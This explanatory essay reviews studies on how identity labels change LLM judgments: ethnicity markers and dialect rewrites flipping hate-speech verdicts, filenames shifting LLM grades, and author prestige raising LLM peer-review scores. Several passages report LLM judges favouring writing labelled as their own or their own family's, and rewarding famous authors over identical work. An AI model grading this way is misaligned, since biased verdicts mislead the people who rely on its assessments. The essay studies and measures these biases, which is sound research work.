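Hate-speech classifiers usually label text as either hateful or not hateful, so researchers can count how often the label flips instead of estimating this from agreement scores. Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Who Speaks Matters* with 3,000 English posts from forums such as Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Human annotators had judged 600 posts hateful and 2,400 not hateful. Four LLMs classified each post unchanged, then again with a sign that the speaker was African-American, British, Indian, Jamaican or Singaporean.

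The sign of the speaker's ethnicity took one of two forms. The first was a phrase before the post, as in "The Indian person said, 'Let's go eat food today'", which left the wording of the post unchanged. In the second, a model rewrote the post in dialect, so the same invitation became "Chalo na, let's go eat some food today".

The table gives the share of posts whose class differed from the class of the bare post:

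| Model | African-American | British | Indian | Jamaican | Singaporean | Dialect versions (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.03% | 12.73% | 22.91% | 18.50% | 12.43% | 12.10–15.33% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.66% | 3.23% | 3.26% | 3.46% | 3.00% | 8.86–12.56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.33% | 10.00% | 12.53% | 11.47% | 9.53% | 19.96–23.03% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.33% | 1.83% | 2.23% | 1.90% | 1.83% | 7.73–10.73% |

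Stating that the speaker was "African-American" changed the most classifications in all four models. The gap between the ethnicity labels that changed the most and fewest classifications was half a percentage point for GPT-4 Turbo, or about 15 posts in 3,000, and 348 posts for Llama 3 8B.

GPT-4 Turbo's rates are low enough that run-to-run variation could explain much of them. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 judged the same news comments twice, and 2.4% of its toxicity verdicts changed. That study used a different model and task, but Malik and colleagues report no repeat run of their own. Setting the temperature to zero, as they did, doesn't remove all such variation.

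### Mostly towards "not hateful"

In most of the models, verdicts that changed typically went from "hateful" to "not hateful". Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo rarely changed a verdict of "not hateful". Such verdicts were more likely to change under African-American or Jamaican markers than under the others. Both directions matter to a moderator, since a change to "not hateful" leaves hateful posts up and a change to "hateful" takes harmless ones down.

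In the paper's introduction, however, Malik and colleagues write that non-hateful posts flipped more, and that in most cases the British versions flipped more than the rest. The first claim may refer to the number of flips rather than the rate, because the collection has four times as many non-hateful posts as hateful ones. If 5% of the non-hateful posts and 15% of the hateful ones flipped, there would be 120 non-hateful flips and 90 hateful ones. The second claim doesn't fit the paper's flip rates. "British" never had the highest flip rate among the stated ethnicities, and British dialect had the highest rate among the dialects only for Llama 3 70B.

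Llama 3 8B must have flipped a fair number of its judgments in both directions. On posts with no stated ethnicity, its reported accuracy was 95% and its recall (the share of hateful posts it found) was 91%, which implies that it called at most about 650 posts hateful. Adding the label "African-American" flipped 721 judgments, so at least 70 or so must have changed from not hateful to hateful.

### A remark, or a report of a remark

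Every comparison in the study is between a post with a phrase stating the speaker's ethnicity and a post without one. The added phrase also turns the post into reported speech. The prompt told the models to classify "the entire input", which then becomes a sentence about what somebody said. Such a sentence can report a hateful remark without being hateful itself, as a newspaper article can.

People also distinguish reported speech from a speaker's own words. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) had gender-queer annotators judge posts containing slurs against their own community. When the annotators were told to assume an outsider wrote a post, they were less likely to call it harmful if it quoted or recalled someone else's words. Reported speech could therefore change a label from "hateful" to "not hateful"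 whatever the speaker's ethnicity, and most of the flips went in that direction.

Wording unrelated to identity can also change a classifier's output. Claude Haiku classified "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not when Yue replaced "you" with "they".

The missing control is a neutral attribution, such as "A person said". Both "A person said" and "The Indian person said" introduce reported speech, so any difference between them beyond noise would come from the ethnicity. Germani and Spitale included a condition like this when they varied nationality, and "a person" had little effect on its own. But they measured whether models agreed with an opinion, and quotation marks matter less for that than for detecting hate speech.

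Comparing the ethnicities with one another is a partial substitute, because all five versions are reported speech. With only two classes, the versions for two ethnicities differ exactly when one of them flipped from the bare post and the other didn't. If *a* and *b* are the two flip rates in the table and *o* is the share of posts that flipped under both, then

flip rate between the two ethnicities = *a* + *b* − 2*o*

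The overlap *o* can't be larger than the smaller of the two rates, so the result is at least the difference between them. For Llama 3 8B, "African-American" and "Singaporean" must have produced different classes for at least 11.6% of posts, and reported speech can't explain those changes. For GPT-4 Turbo, the flip rate between "African-American" and "British" could be from 0.5% to 4.2%, and at the lower end the choice of ethnicity would hardly matter.

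Malik and colleagues found that the posts whose classification flipped under one stated ethnicity tended to be the same ones that flipped under another. The overlap was greater than it was for dialects. A shared cause such as reported speech would produce this pattern, but so would borderline posts that flip no matter what is added to them.

The substitute is only partial because it can't detect an effect shared by all five ethnicities, and merely naming a group might have such an effect. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite earlier work in which identity terms became false signals of toxicity because they appeared so often in abusive training examples. To separate these effects, an experimenter needs to test the bare post, the post with "A person said", and the post with each named ethnicity.

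### Dialect as an unstated label

Dialect works as an implicit author label because it can reveal something about the author. It stays in the text when engineers remove the explicit label, so it remains as a proxy. In three of the four models, dialect caused more flips than stated ethnicity did, and Malik and colleagues conclude that LLMs handle dialect badly.

The rewriting changed more than the dialect. In one post, the writer wanted to shoot some children "like a good American", while the British version called for "a good ol' fashioned British bashing". Llama 3 8B classified the first as hateful and the second as not hateful. Because the threat had become milder, the change in classification is poor evidence about how the model treats British speakers. About 2.5% of the generated texts were also refusals or nonsense. Generated dialect may also be too weak a test. *LLMs Silently Correct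 African American English* (2026) reports that tests using synthetic versions of African American English underestimate the effects of the real dialect.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on a widely used collection of tweets. Among tweets that annotators had found inoffensive, the classifier wrongly labeled 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English typical of white users. They also tested single phrases on Perspective API, Google's comment-scoring service, which closes at the end of 2026. "I saw him yesterday" got a toxicity score of 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as harmless, got 95%.

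Particular words explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found that the racial gap tended to persist among tweets containing the same keyword. One of their classifiers was 2.7 times as likely to label a tweet containing the b-word as hate speech when its language was typical of Black users. Tweets that share a keyword can still differ in every other word, so they are not matched pairs.

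### Telling annotators who probably wrote a tweet

Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the words stayed the same and only the information about the author changed. They gave 1,351 tweets to paid online workers, with five judgments per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also learned which dialect it appeared to be in, and a third was encouraged to think about the author's likely race. These are the results for tweets in African American English:

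| Information given | "Could offend anyone": yes | "Offensive to you": yes |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the one for dialect in the last column. So the information made people more lenient, though it is less clear why. The workers, three quarters of whom were white, may have understood the tweets better or, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, may have wanted not to seem prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that telling annotators an author's race can reinforce their biases instead of suppressing them.

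In this experiment the label always fitted the text, because a program had inferred the dialect from the tweet's words, and the label helped explain those words. Malik and colleagues added ethnicity labels to posts regardless of who had written them or what they were about, so the label often explained nothing in the text.

### Slurs that depend on the speaker

The best case for telling a classifier about the speaker comes from reclaimed slurs, which the group they once insulted now uses with pride or affection. The same sentence can be friendly from a member of the group and abusive from anyone else, so a classifier that gives both speakers the same answer will get one of them wrong.

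To measure how much the speaker matters, Dorn and colleagues put eight different slurs into each of 109 tweets by non-binary users and had annotators judge every version twice. The annotators called 15.5% of the posts harmful when they assumed the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and 82.4% when they assumed the author was an outsider.

The annotators' instructions partly explain the size of this gap. They defined harm so that most criteria, including pejorative use of a slur and stereotyping a minority, counted only if the author was an outsider. An annotator who applied this definition would find far fewer harmful posts by group members.

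In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked annotators from the communities concerned to read 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word. The annotators decided whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author was an outsider. For the n-word and the f-word, they tended to want fewer posts reported for in-group authors. But they often disagreed with one another, even when they supposed that the author was in the group. Krippendorff's alpha for those judgments was between 0.17 and 0.20, which is very low.

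Chance and colleagues also compared these judgments with scores from Perspective API, which reads only the text. For each post, they measured the gap between the score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 if the author was in the group and 0.14 if not. For the f-word, the two gaps were nearly equal, and for the b-word, which people of all kinds now use, the gap was slightly smaller for in-group authors. A classifier that reads only the text therefore isn't necessarily neutral about the author, since Perspective scored posts with the n-word much as if every author were an outsider.

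Dorn and colleagues added the sentence "An ingroup member wrote the following post" to the prompts of three LLMs from 2023. The added sentence did not make Llama 2's flags more accurate. Annotators considered 19% of the flagged posts harmful without the sentence and 18% with it, compared with about 15.5% if every post had been flagged. The figure rose to 40% when the prompt included four worked examples with explanations. Stating that the author was an outsider was more effective, and Llama 2 then flagged 80% of the harmful posts instead of 54%.

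The meaning of a message can depend on who sends it, even when it contains no slur. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message to a 13-year-old, "don't tell your mum about our chats". From an unknown adult it may be a step in grooming, and from an older brother or sister it may be about a surprise present. The relationship between the two people matters here, as the relationship between speaker and target does with a slur. Ethnicity on its own is a crude substitute for that relationship. Knowing that a speaker is Jamaican might affect how to judge a post that uses the n-word, but it has no obvious bearing on a threat to shoot children. Malik and colleagues don't separate these cases, so their flip rates combine changes that a defender of speaker context would welcome with changes that nobody would.

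### Moderation systems in 2026

Text classifiers have long had trouble recognising reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which four systems classified only about 18% to 40% of reclaimed uses correctly, although they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Their own test covered five open systems, including two current moderation models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones.

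*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general LLMs on the same 300 posts. The systems' agreement with the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was lowest for the n-word. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its developers built it for requests to chatbots, so the test suits it badly. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time, and only two systems did better, both with extra instructions.

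The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group before they judged whether a slur was reclaimed. The models' prompts, as Chance and Chang describe them, explained the task but didn't specify who the author was. This difference puts the models at a slight disadvantage in the comparison and may explain some of the disagreement.

The extra instructions, which defined reclaimed and derogatory use, improved the results of GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two of the moderation systems but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. One of the systems that improved, Google's ShieldGemma, was told that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules. The average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang see this as general leniency rather than better judgment. That seems slightly harsh, since the drop was about twice as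 large for reclaimed posts, but the model also became more likely to miss real abuse.

### Claimed and guessed identities

Moderation systems rarely have verified information about who an author is, so they have to rely on what users say about themselves or on a guess. Someone who wants to post abuse about a group has a reason to claim to belong to it.

A few false labels can cause a classifier to miss many harmful posts. Suppose 1,000 posts like those of Dorn and colleagues carry the label "in-group", and 100 of the labels are wrong. If annotators found harm at the same rates as in that study, about 140 of the 900 posts by real members would be harmful, as would about 82 of the 100 posts by outsiders. The mislabeled tenth of the posts would then contain 37% of the harmful ones, and a classifier that relied on the label would be lenient with them.

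*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested whether looking for users' identities in their biographies helps classifiers recognise reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs. Nineteen teams built classifiers, and some entered Italian or Spanish versions both with the posts alone and with users' biographies added. Scores were lower with biographies in 15 of the 24 comparisons, although the organisers had expected them to help. The largest gain was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest loss was 0.15.

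Part of the problem was that many biographies contained nothing relevant, such as "Music lover" or "Madrid". In Italian, the words of the post also did much to show whether a term was reclaimed, which left little for a biography to add. One slur appeared 25 times in the test posts and was reclaimed every time, while "trans" appeared 456 times and was reclaimed in only five. The result is weak evidence against speaker context in general, but it suggests that the information platforms actually have is a poor version of that context.

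In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) used an LLM to guess from each post and biography whether the author belonged to or sided with the LGBTQ+ community. They then trained a second model on those guesses and combined it with a hate-speech classifier. The combination scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, against 0.90 and 0.67 for an ordinary classifier that read the same text, and neither difference was statistically significant. They acknowledge that profiling users this way raises concerns about privacy, consent, stereotyping and error, so they used the guesses only in training and published none about individuals.

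The LLMs' guesses about an author's group have the same weakness as the "partisan" label on the politicians' posts, because they are based partly on the words being classified. If an LLM guesses that the author is in the group because a slur is used affectionately, that guess isn't independent evidence that the use was affectionate.

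## Grading the same writing under different author names

In hate-speech detection, the speaker's identity can change what the words mean. It should matter less when grading writing, because the quality is in the text itself. Most large AI conferences hide authors' names from reviewers so that reputation doesn't affect their judgment. But LLMs now do some of this work, and the texts they receive sometimes include a name. Popov notes that leading economics journals began using an AI tool called Refine.ink in 2026 to check manuscripts before publication. To test whether a very small cue could change an LLM's grade, Popov gave three current models the same documents under different filenames.

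### Four documents and six filenames

The first experiment used four pieces of Popov's own writing, none of which had been online: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a short exam answer on economics and an extract from a book for general readers. Popov chose them because they aren't very good, so their marks had room to rise. The experiment on nationality was weaker because it left little room for higher marks.

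The file was named either "Document" or "Document_from_" followed by Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon graded the quality of the writing from 0 to 10, to one decimal place and without giving reasons. Each model graded each version 152 times, always in a new conversation, for a total of 10,944 gradings.

Repeating the grading averages out run-to-run variation. For the same document and filename, 95% of Sonnet's individual marks fell between 0.52 points below and 0.72 points above its average. A difference of 0.2 points would be almost impossible to detect reliably from one pair of marks, but it can be clear when comparing averages of 152 marks.

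Popov's published comparisons are enough to work out how far each name moved a model's average mark from the mark for plain "Document":

| Grader | Sergey | Chen | The grader's own family | Rival LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

All three models gave a higher average mark to files with a person's name than to files without one. Similarly, GPT-3.5 had judged more statements true when either party's name was attached.

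GPT and Gemini gave the same writing lower marks under an LLM's name than under no name, while Sonnet gave it higher marks. Popov concludes that Sonnet prefers writing labelled as an LLM's to writing labelled as a person's, but the comparison averages "Sergey" with the file that had no name. The three LLM names are level with "Sergey" alone, at +0.25, so the apparent preference comes entirely from Sonnet's low marks for the unnamed file.

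### An average of nearly zero

On average, the name Chen cost a document nothing with GPT and 0.05 points with the other two models, compared with Sergey. That looks negligible, and much milder than the drop in agreement when a statement came from "a person from China". The averages hide a lot, though:

| Chen's mark minus Sergey's | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
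| Teaching assignment | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Book extract | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Chess overview | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Exam answer | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Gemini gave Chen 0.24 points more than Sergey for the exam answer and 0.35 less for the book extract. The standard errors are 0.04 and 0.03, so run-to-run variation can't explain these differences. The direction of the difference depended on the text, so a researcher who looked only at the average would report almost no effect.

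All three models gave Chen the higher mark on the exam answer, but one document is far too little evidence of a stereotype about Asian students and technical subjects. The exam answer was also the shortest of the four documents, and the difference between GPT's marks is small enough to be chance.

The same thing happened with LLM names. Compared with rivals' names, Claude's name lowered the mark Sonnet gave by 0.56 points on the book extract and 0.49 on the chess overview, but raised it by 0.75 on the exam answer. The average effect across all four texts, including the teaching assignment, was about −0.10.

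Across all six filenames, the largest difference within a single document was 0.39 points for GPT, 0.85 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, each time on the book extract. The marks were out of ten, but all 10,944 fell between 2.5 and 6.8. Sonnet's best and worst documents were only 1.9 points apart on average, so changing the filename could move its mark for the book extract by almost half that much.

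Three marks (3.5, 4.5 and 5.8) make up 76% of Sonnet's answers, so an average rise of 0.2 points can come from large changes in some gradings rather than a small change in every one. For example, one grading in five could have gone from 3.5 to 4.5 while the rest stayed the same. With a pass mark of 4, 20% of gradings would then change from fail to pass.

### The lasting part and the document-specific part

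Popov divides the effect of a name on a document into two parts:

effect = lasting part + document-specific part

The lasting part is the name's average effect over all the documents, and the document-specific part is what remains of its effect on each document after subtracting that average. For Gemini's treatment of Chen and Sergey, the lasting part is −0.05. The document-specific parts are −0.06 for the assignment, −0.30 for the book extract, +0.06 for the chess overview and +0.29 for the exam answer.

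To compare the two over all the names, Popov works out a typical size for each (a standard deviation) and squares it, so that positive and negative effects can't cancel. The lasting share is then

lasting² ÷ (lasting² + document-specific²)

Sonnet's typical sizes were 0.11 for the lasting part and 0.22 for the document-specific part, which gives a lasting share of about a fifth.

Four documents are too few for this calculation, because their document-specific effects won't average out exactly and any remainder is counted as lasting. Popov therefore ran a second experiment with 90 texts, which LLMs from three companies wrote from the same 30 briefs. The briefs included a parking appeal, a week of student meals and the Welsh property market. This experiment used eight filenames, with "Catherine" and a version number added. Each model graded each text 12 times under each filename, for a total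 of 25,920 gradings.

| Grader | Lasting share, four human texts | Lasting share, 90 LLM texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% (51–95%) | 64% (59–70%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19% (10–88%) | 18% (13–26%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% (53–92%) | 63% (58–69%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which are very wide for the four human texts. The shares are believable because of the second experiment.

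Popov describes the document-specific effect as at least as big as the lasting one, but in the second experiment that is true only of Sonnet. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points for each name would leave about four fifths of the problem for Sonnet, but could remove more than half of it for GPT and Gemini.

These shares cover all the names together, and the share for a particular pair can be very different. In the first experiment, the lasting share of Gemini's Chen–Sergey difference was only about 6%, by the same kind of calculation. Gemini's high overall share comes more from LLM names, which lowered its marks on all four documents. On the 90 LLM-written texts, all three models gave lower marks under LLM names than under people's names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average.

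The second experiment also measured whether models favour their own family's writing when the filename doesn't identify the family. After adjusting for each grader's strictness and each writer's quality, Gemini scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher and GPT scored its own 0.34 higher, while Sonnet scored its own 0.28 lower. Removing the filename would not change this, because the effect comes from the text. Adding the correct family name to these texts raised scores by another 0.16 for Gemini and about 0.02 for the other two.

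A plainer label had a more consistent effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten LLMs to rate sets of 20 story ingredients that LLMs had picked from a list of 200, so the writing style couldn't reveal the source. Each set was labelled "your own selection" or "another language model", and half the time the label was false. On a seven-point scale, sets labelled "own" scored 0.43 points higher than sets labelled "other", while the true source made no detectable difference. Compared with a blind condition, six of the models raised their ratings for "own" and lowered them for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings for "own", GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings for "other", and Llama 4 Maverick lowered its ratings for both. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals,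 the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 out of ten but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Perhaps LLMs connect "your own" with themselves more readily than they do a product name in a filename, though the tasks and most of the models were different.

### The same file, delivered differently

Popov reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' LLMs. It strips the names from uploaded files, so Popov wrote the filename into the prompt along with the text. To see whether this mattered, Popov gave Sonnet the exam answer in two other ways:

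| How Sonnet received the exam answer | No name | "Claude" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, through OpenRouter | 3.56 | 4.25 | +0.69 |
| In the prompt, through Claude's own software | 5.57 | 5.58 | +0.01 |
| As an uploaded file, through Claude's own software | 4.77 | 4.49 | −0.28 |

The same name on the same text raised the mark, lowered it or left it unchanged. The delivery route also changed the mark for the unnamed file by up to two points, more than any filename did. Popov suggests that the surrounding software, tools and instructions caused these differences.

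This was an exploratory check with one model and one document, so it can't show which route is typical. But it does limit how far the main experiments' results apply to a journal or school that uploads files in the ordinary way. Nobody there would be able to tell from a number alone that the filename had influenced it.

### Scientific papers from famous and obscure places

A grader can learn very little about a writer's ability from the names "Sergey" and "Chen", but the names on a scientific paper can also reveal the researchers' universities and careers. An LLM reviewer is supposed to judge the paper, whereas the 2019 classifier predicted reviewers' decisions.

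Popov cites Rospocher's *Author metadata affects large language model scores in scientific peer review* (2026), which found that authors' publication records and the rank of their institution change the scores LLMs give. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, varied the author details on 9,030 economics submissions. In 27,090 evaluations, the LLM favoured prominent institutions, men and renowned economists, although it could also distinguish good papers from bad ones.

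In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) used only ten papers, all recent articles from the journal PNAS, and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, act as editor and reviewer. They attached 40 invented authors to each paper, and placed each author in turn at Harvard, Stanford and a little-known public university in each of their states. With 50 repeats, five separate questions and a small blind condition, this produced 402,500 answers. They disguised the titles and abstracts because the model had recognised who wrote six of the ten papers.

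Papers from the less prestigious universities scored 1.0% lower with the "editor" and 0.6% lower with the "reviewer", a difference of at most one point on a scale that ends at 100. The reviewer's rate of recommending rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2%. The editor's rejection rate stayed close to 10%, as would be expected if the model rejected one of the ten papers nearly every time and the other nine almost never.

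These small effects may not hold for weaker papers, because all ten papers tested had already passed review at a leading journal. Howell and colleagues expect a name to matter more for papers closer to rejection.

Naming an author seemed to matter more than which university the author came from. It lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, or about a quarter. The regression has separate terms for university, gender and race, so the 1.7 points appear to apply to a white man at Harvard or Stanford. For a white man at one of the other universities, the drop would be about 1.2 points. Both figures depend on a blind condition with 500 answers per question, compared with 80,000 with names. With a rejection rate of around 8%, 500 independent answers have a standard error of about 1.2 points (less if the rejections come from one or two papers), so the size of the drop is quite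 uncertain.

In the audit, authors' gender made almost no difference overall, but the average hid opposite effects. Women at the less prestigious universities tended to get lower reviewer scores and more rejections than men there, and the pattern was reversed at Harvard and Stanford. Each difference could be chance on its own, but the contrast between the two kinds of university, 1.6 percentage points in the rejection rate, remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

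Newer models also respond to reputation. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, gave five models 600 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The author was either unnamed or described at one of three levels, from "a less established researcher" to a famous one with over 100,000 citations. All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol rated the same papers 0.2 to 0.6 points higher for the famous author than for the less established one. Claude Opus 5 rated them 0.5 points higher.

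ICLR ratings run from 0 to 10 in steps of two, so a rise of 0.5 is equivalent to one paper in four moving up a step, such as from 4 ("borderline reject") to 6 ("weak accept"). The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Zhao and colleagues report the average gap over the five models as 0.32 in one comparison and 0.18 in another, for what seems to be the same set-up.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) found no effect of author information on review scores. Two older open models reviewed 165 ICLR papers with the authors hidden, listed at highly ranked institutions, or listed at invented institutions with modest names. In that order, the average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 from Qwen2.5-VL, and 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08 from Pixtral-Large.

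This is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. When no author was named, both models gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected and to papers they had clearly accepted. If a model's scores barely change with a paper's quality, they may not change much with anything else, including the author's name. Averages over 165 papers could also hide effects that differ from paper to paper, as they did in Popov's experiments.

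In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) varied the author details on machine-learning papers and found a strong bias linked to the authors' institutions. Howell and colleagues report that other biases looked muted in the models' ratings but reappeared in the probabilities the models assigned to each possible rating.

### Human referees and a Nobel laureate

Huber, Inoua and colleagues tested human referees in *Nobel and novice* (2022). They used a real economics paper by Vernon Smith, who had a Nobel prize and 54,000 citations, and his former student Sabiou Inoua, who had 42 citations. They invited 3,300 people to review the paper, and each invitation named only Smith, only Inoua or neither.

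*Pandora's Box* reports that 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Only 821 people agreed, a quarter of those invited, so the percentages presumably leave out people who never replied. Reviewers who accept because of a famous name may also judge the paper more kindly, so the researchers took the people who had agreed without seeing a name and randomly assigned them a version with Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

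According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026), 65% of reviewers recommended rejection when only the unknown author was named, and 23% did when only the laureate was named.

That is a difference of 42 percentage points, compared with half a point for prestige in the GPT-4o-mini audit. These figures don't show that people are far more biased than LLMs, because the tests were different. A Nobel prize is a stronger signal than a job at Harvard, and many reviewers were ready to reject the economics paper, whereas the ten PNAS articles were unlikely to be rejected. Howell and colleagues had no human reviewers for the same papers and say they can't tell whether the model exaggerates or reduces human bias.

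Zhao and colleagues came closer to a comparison by examining the human ratings of about 18,800 ICLR submissions. The conference hides authors' names, but many authors post their papers online before the review starts, so reviewers can look up who wrote them. If reputation influences reviewers, ratings should rise more steeply with reputation among the papers already online, and they did. For each step on a ten-step ranking of the authors' institutions, the average rating rose by 0.071 points for papers already online and 0.050 points for the rest. Over the whole ranking, the difference is about 0.19 points.

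Authors who post early tend to come from better-known institutions, so Zhao and colleagues treat this difference as an upper limit. It is smaller than the rise in most of the LLMs, but the LLMs were told explicitly about reputation, while many human reviewers presumably never looked for this information. Reputation most affected whether a paper reached a rating of about 3.5 to 4.5, near the line between acceptance and rejection, and had almost no effect on clear cases.

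### A score that predicts publication

A study by Lu and colleagues seems at first to contradict this. They had GPT-4o review papers presented at finance meetings in 2024, with the authors' names and affiliations left in, and then checked which papers the top three finance journals published within two years. After controlling for the authors' universities, publication records and editorial posts, they found that papers scoring one standard deviation higher were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be published, a 44% increase over the base rate of 6.5%. They conclude that who wrote a paper doesn't explain why its score predicts publication.

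That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o ignored the names, because a score can contain both real information about a paper and a bonus for its author. Suppose the model had added two points to every paper with an author at a leading university. The regression holds the university constant, so it would have removed those points before relating the scores to publication, and the result would have been much the same.

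Reputation was also of little use to the model in this sample. All the papers had already been selected for a leading meeting, 82% had an author with an earlier article in a top journal, and none of the measures of standing predicted which 18 of the 276 papers would be published. Testing whether GPT-4o scores papers higher when their authors are well known would require submitting the same finance papers again with the names swapped, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues did in economics.

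## Does the change reflect information or a stereotype?

One of the Austrian manifesto sentences that Vallejo Vera and Driggers used reads "The asylum 'fast-track procedure' must be expanded." A faster procedure can give refugees protection sooner or send them home sooner. With no party name attached, people called the sentence neutral and LLMs called it negative. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" when the sentence comes from the Greens and "negative" when it comes from the FPÖ. That flip could have any of four explanations:

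- Clarification: the name helps to settle what the words mean, perhaps because the Greens use "fast-track" for quick recognition of refugees.
- A true base rate: most FPÖ sentences about asylum really are negative, so this one probably is too.
- An exaggerated base rate: the model treats FPÖ sentences as negative more often than they are. This is the stereotype.
- Disturbance: adding a name changes the answer for some reason that has nothing to do with the party.

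All four can produce the same flip on a single sentence, but they predict different patterns over many sentences and names:

| Explanation | Which texts flip | Direction and size | An invented party's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | those with more than one meaning | depends on the text | no effect |
| True base rate | close calls | towards the group's usual class, by as much as the groups really differ | no effect |
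| Exaggerated base rate | close calls and some clear texts | the same direction, by more than the groups differ | no effect |
| Disturbance | no link to the group's views | much the same for any name, or erratic | same effect as a real name |

A stereotype usually points the same way as the real difference, so only the size of the change, not its direction, can separate a true base rate from an exaggerated one. If 60% of Green sentences and 20% of FPÖ sentences were positive, the odds of "positive" would be 1.5 for the Greens and 0.25 for the FPÖ. Swapping the names should then change the odds by a factor of 6, and a factor of 30 would be an exaggeration.

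### A modest belief can cause a total difference

The size of the change in classes can be misleading because a classifier outputs only the most probable class. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would answer "yes" to a question. Group membership then explains 4% of the variation in their answers. A program that uses these exact figures to give each person the most likely answer for their group will output "yes" for everyone in the first group and "no" for everyone in the second. Group membership explains 100% of the variation in the program's answers, even though the figures it uses are correct.

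In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four LLMs answer survey questions as people of a given age, race, education, politics and other traits. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%.

Picking the most likely answer could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. The models also exaggerated group differences when they had to give a probability for every possible answer. In that format, for the median combination of question and group in the American survey, group membership explained about 10 percentage points more of the variation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for real people. The difference was 8 points when the model gave single answers.

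### Measuring exaggeration

Jeoung and colleagues measured exaggeration directly, by asking LLMs where the American parties stand. Their measure, written γ (gamma), comes from this equation:

model's Republican average = (1 + γ) × real Republican average − γ × real Democratic average

Rearranged, it is easier to read:

γ = (model's Republican average − real Republican average) ÷ (real Republican average − real Democratic average)

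Suppose Republicans average 5.0 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3.0, and the model puts Republicans at 5.6. The model's error is 0.6 and the real gap is 2.0, so γ is 0.6/2.0, or 0.3. This means the model places Republicans too far from Democrats by 30% of the real gap. A γ of zero means the model is accurate, and a negative γ means it understates the difference. If the two parties had the same average, calculating γ would require dividing by zero, so γ can't measure a stereotype that has no real difference behind it.

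The equation comes from *Stereotypes* (2016), in which Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues argue that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth". In their account, people give too much weight to traits that are more common in a group than in the comparison group. Jeoung and colleagues give red hair as an example. Only about 10% of people of Irish descent have it, but that is far more than the 2% or less worldwide, so people picture the Irish as red-haired.

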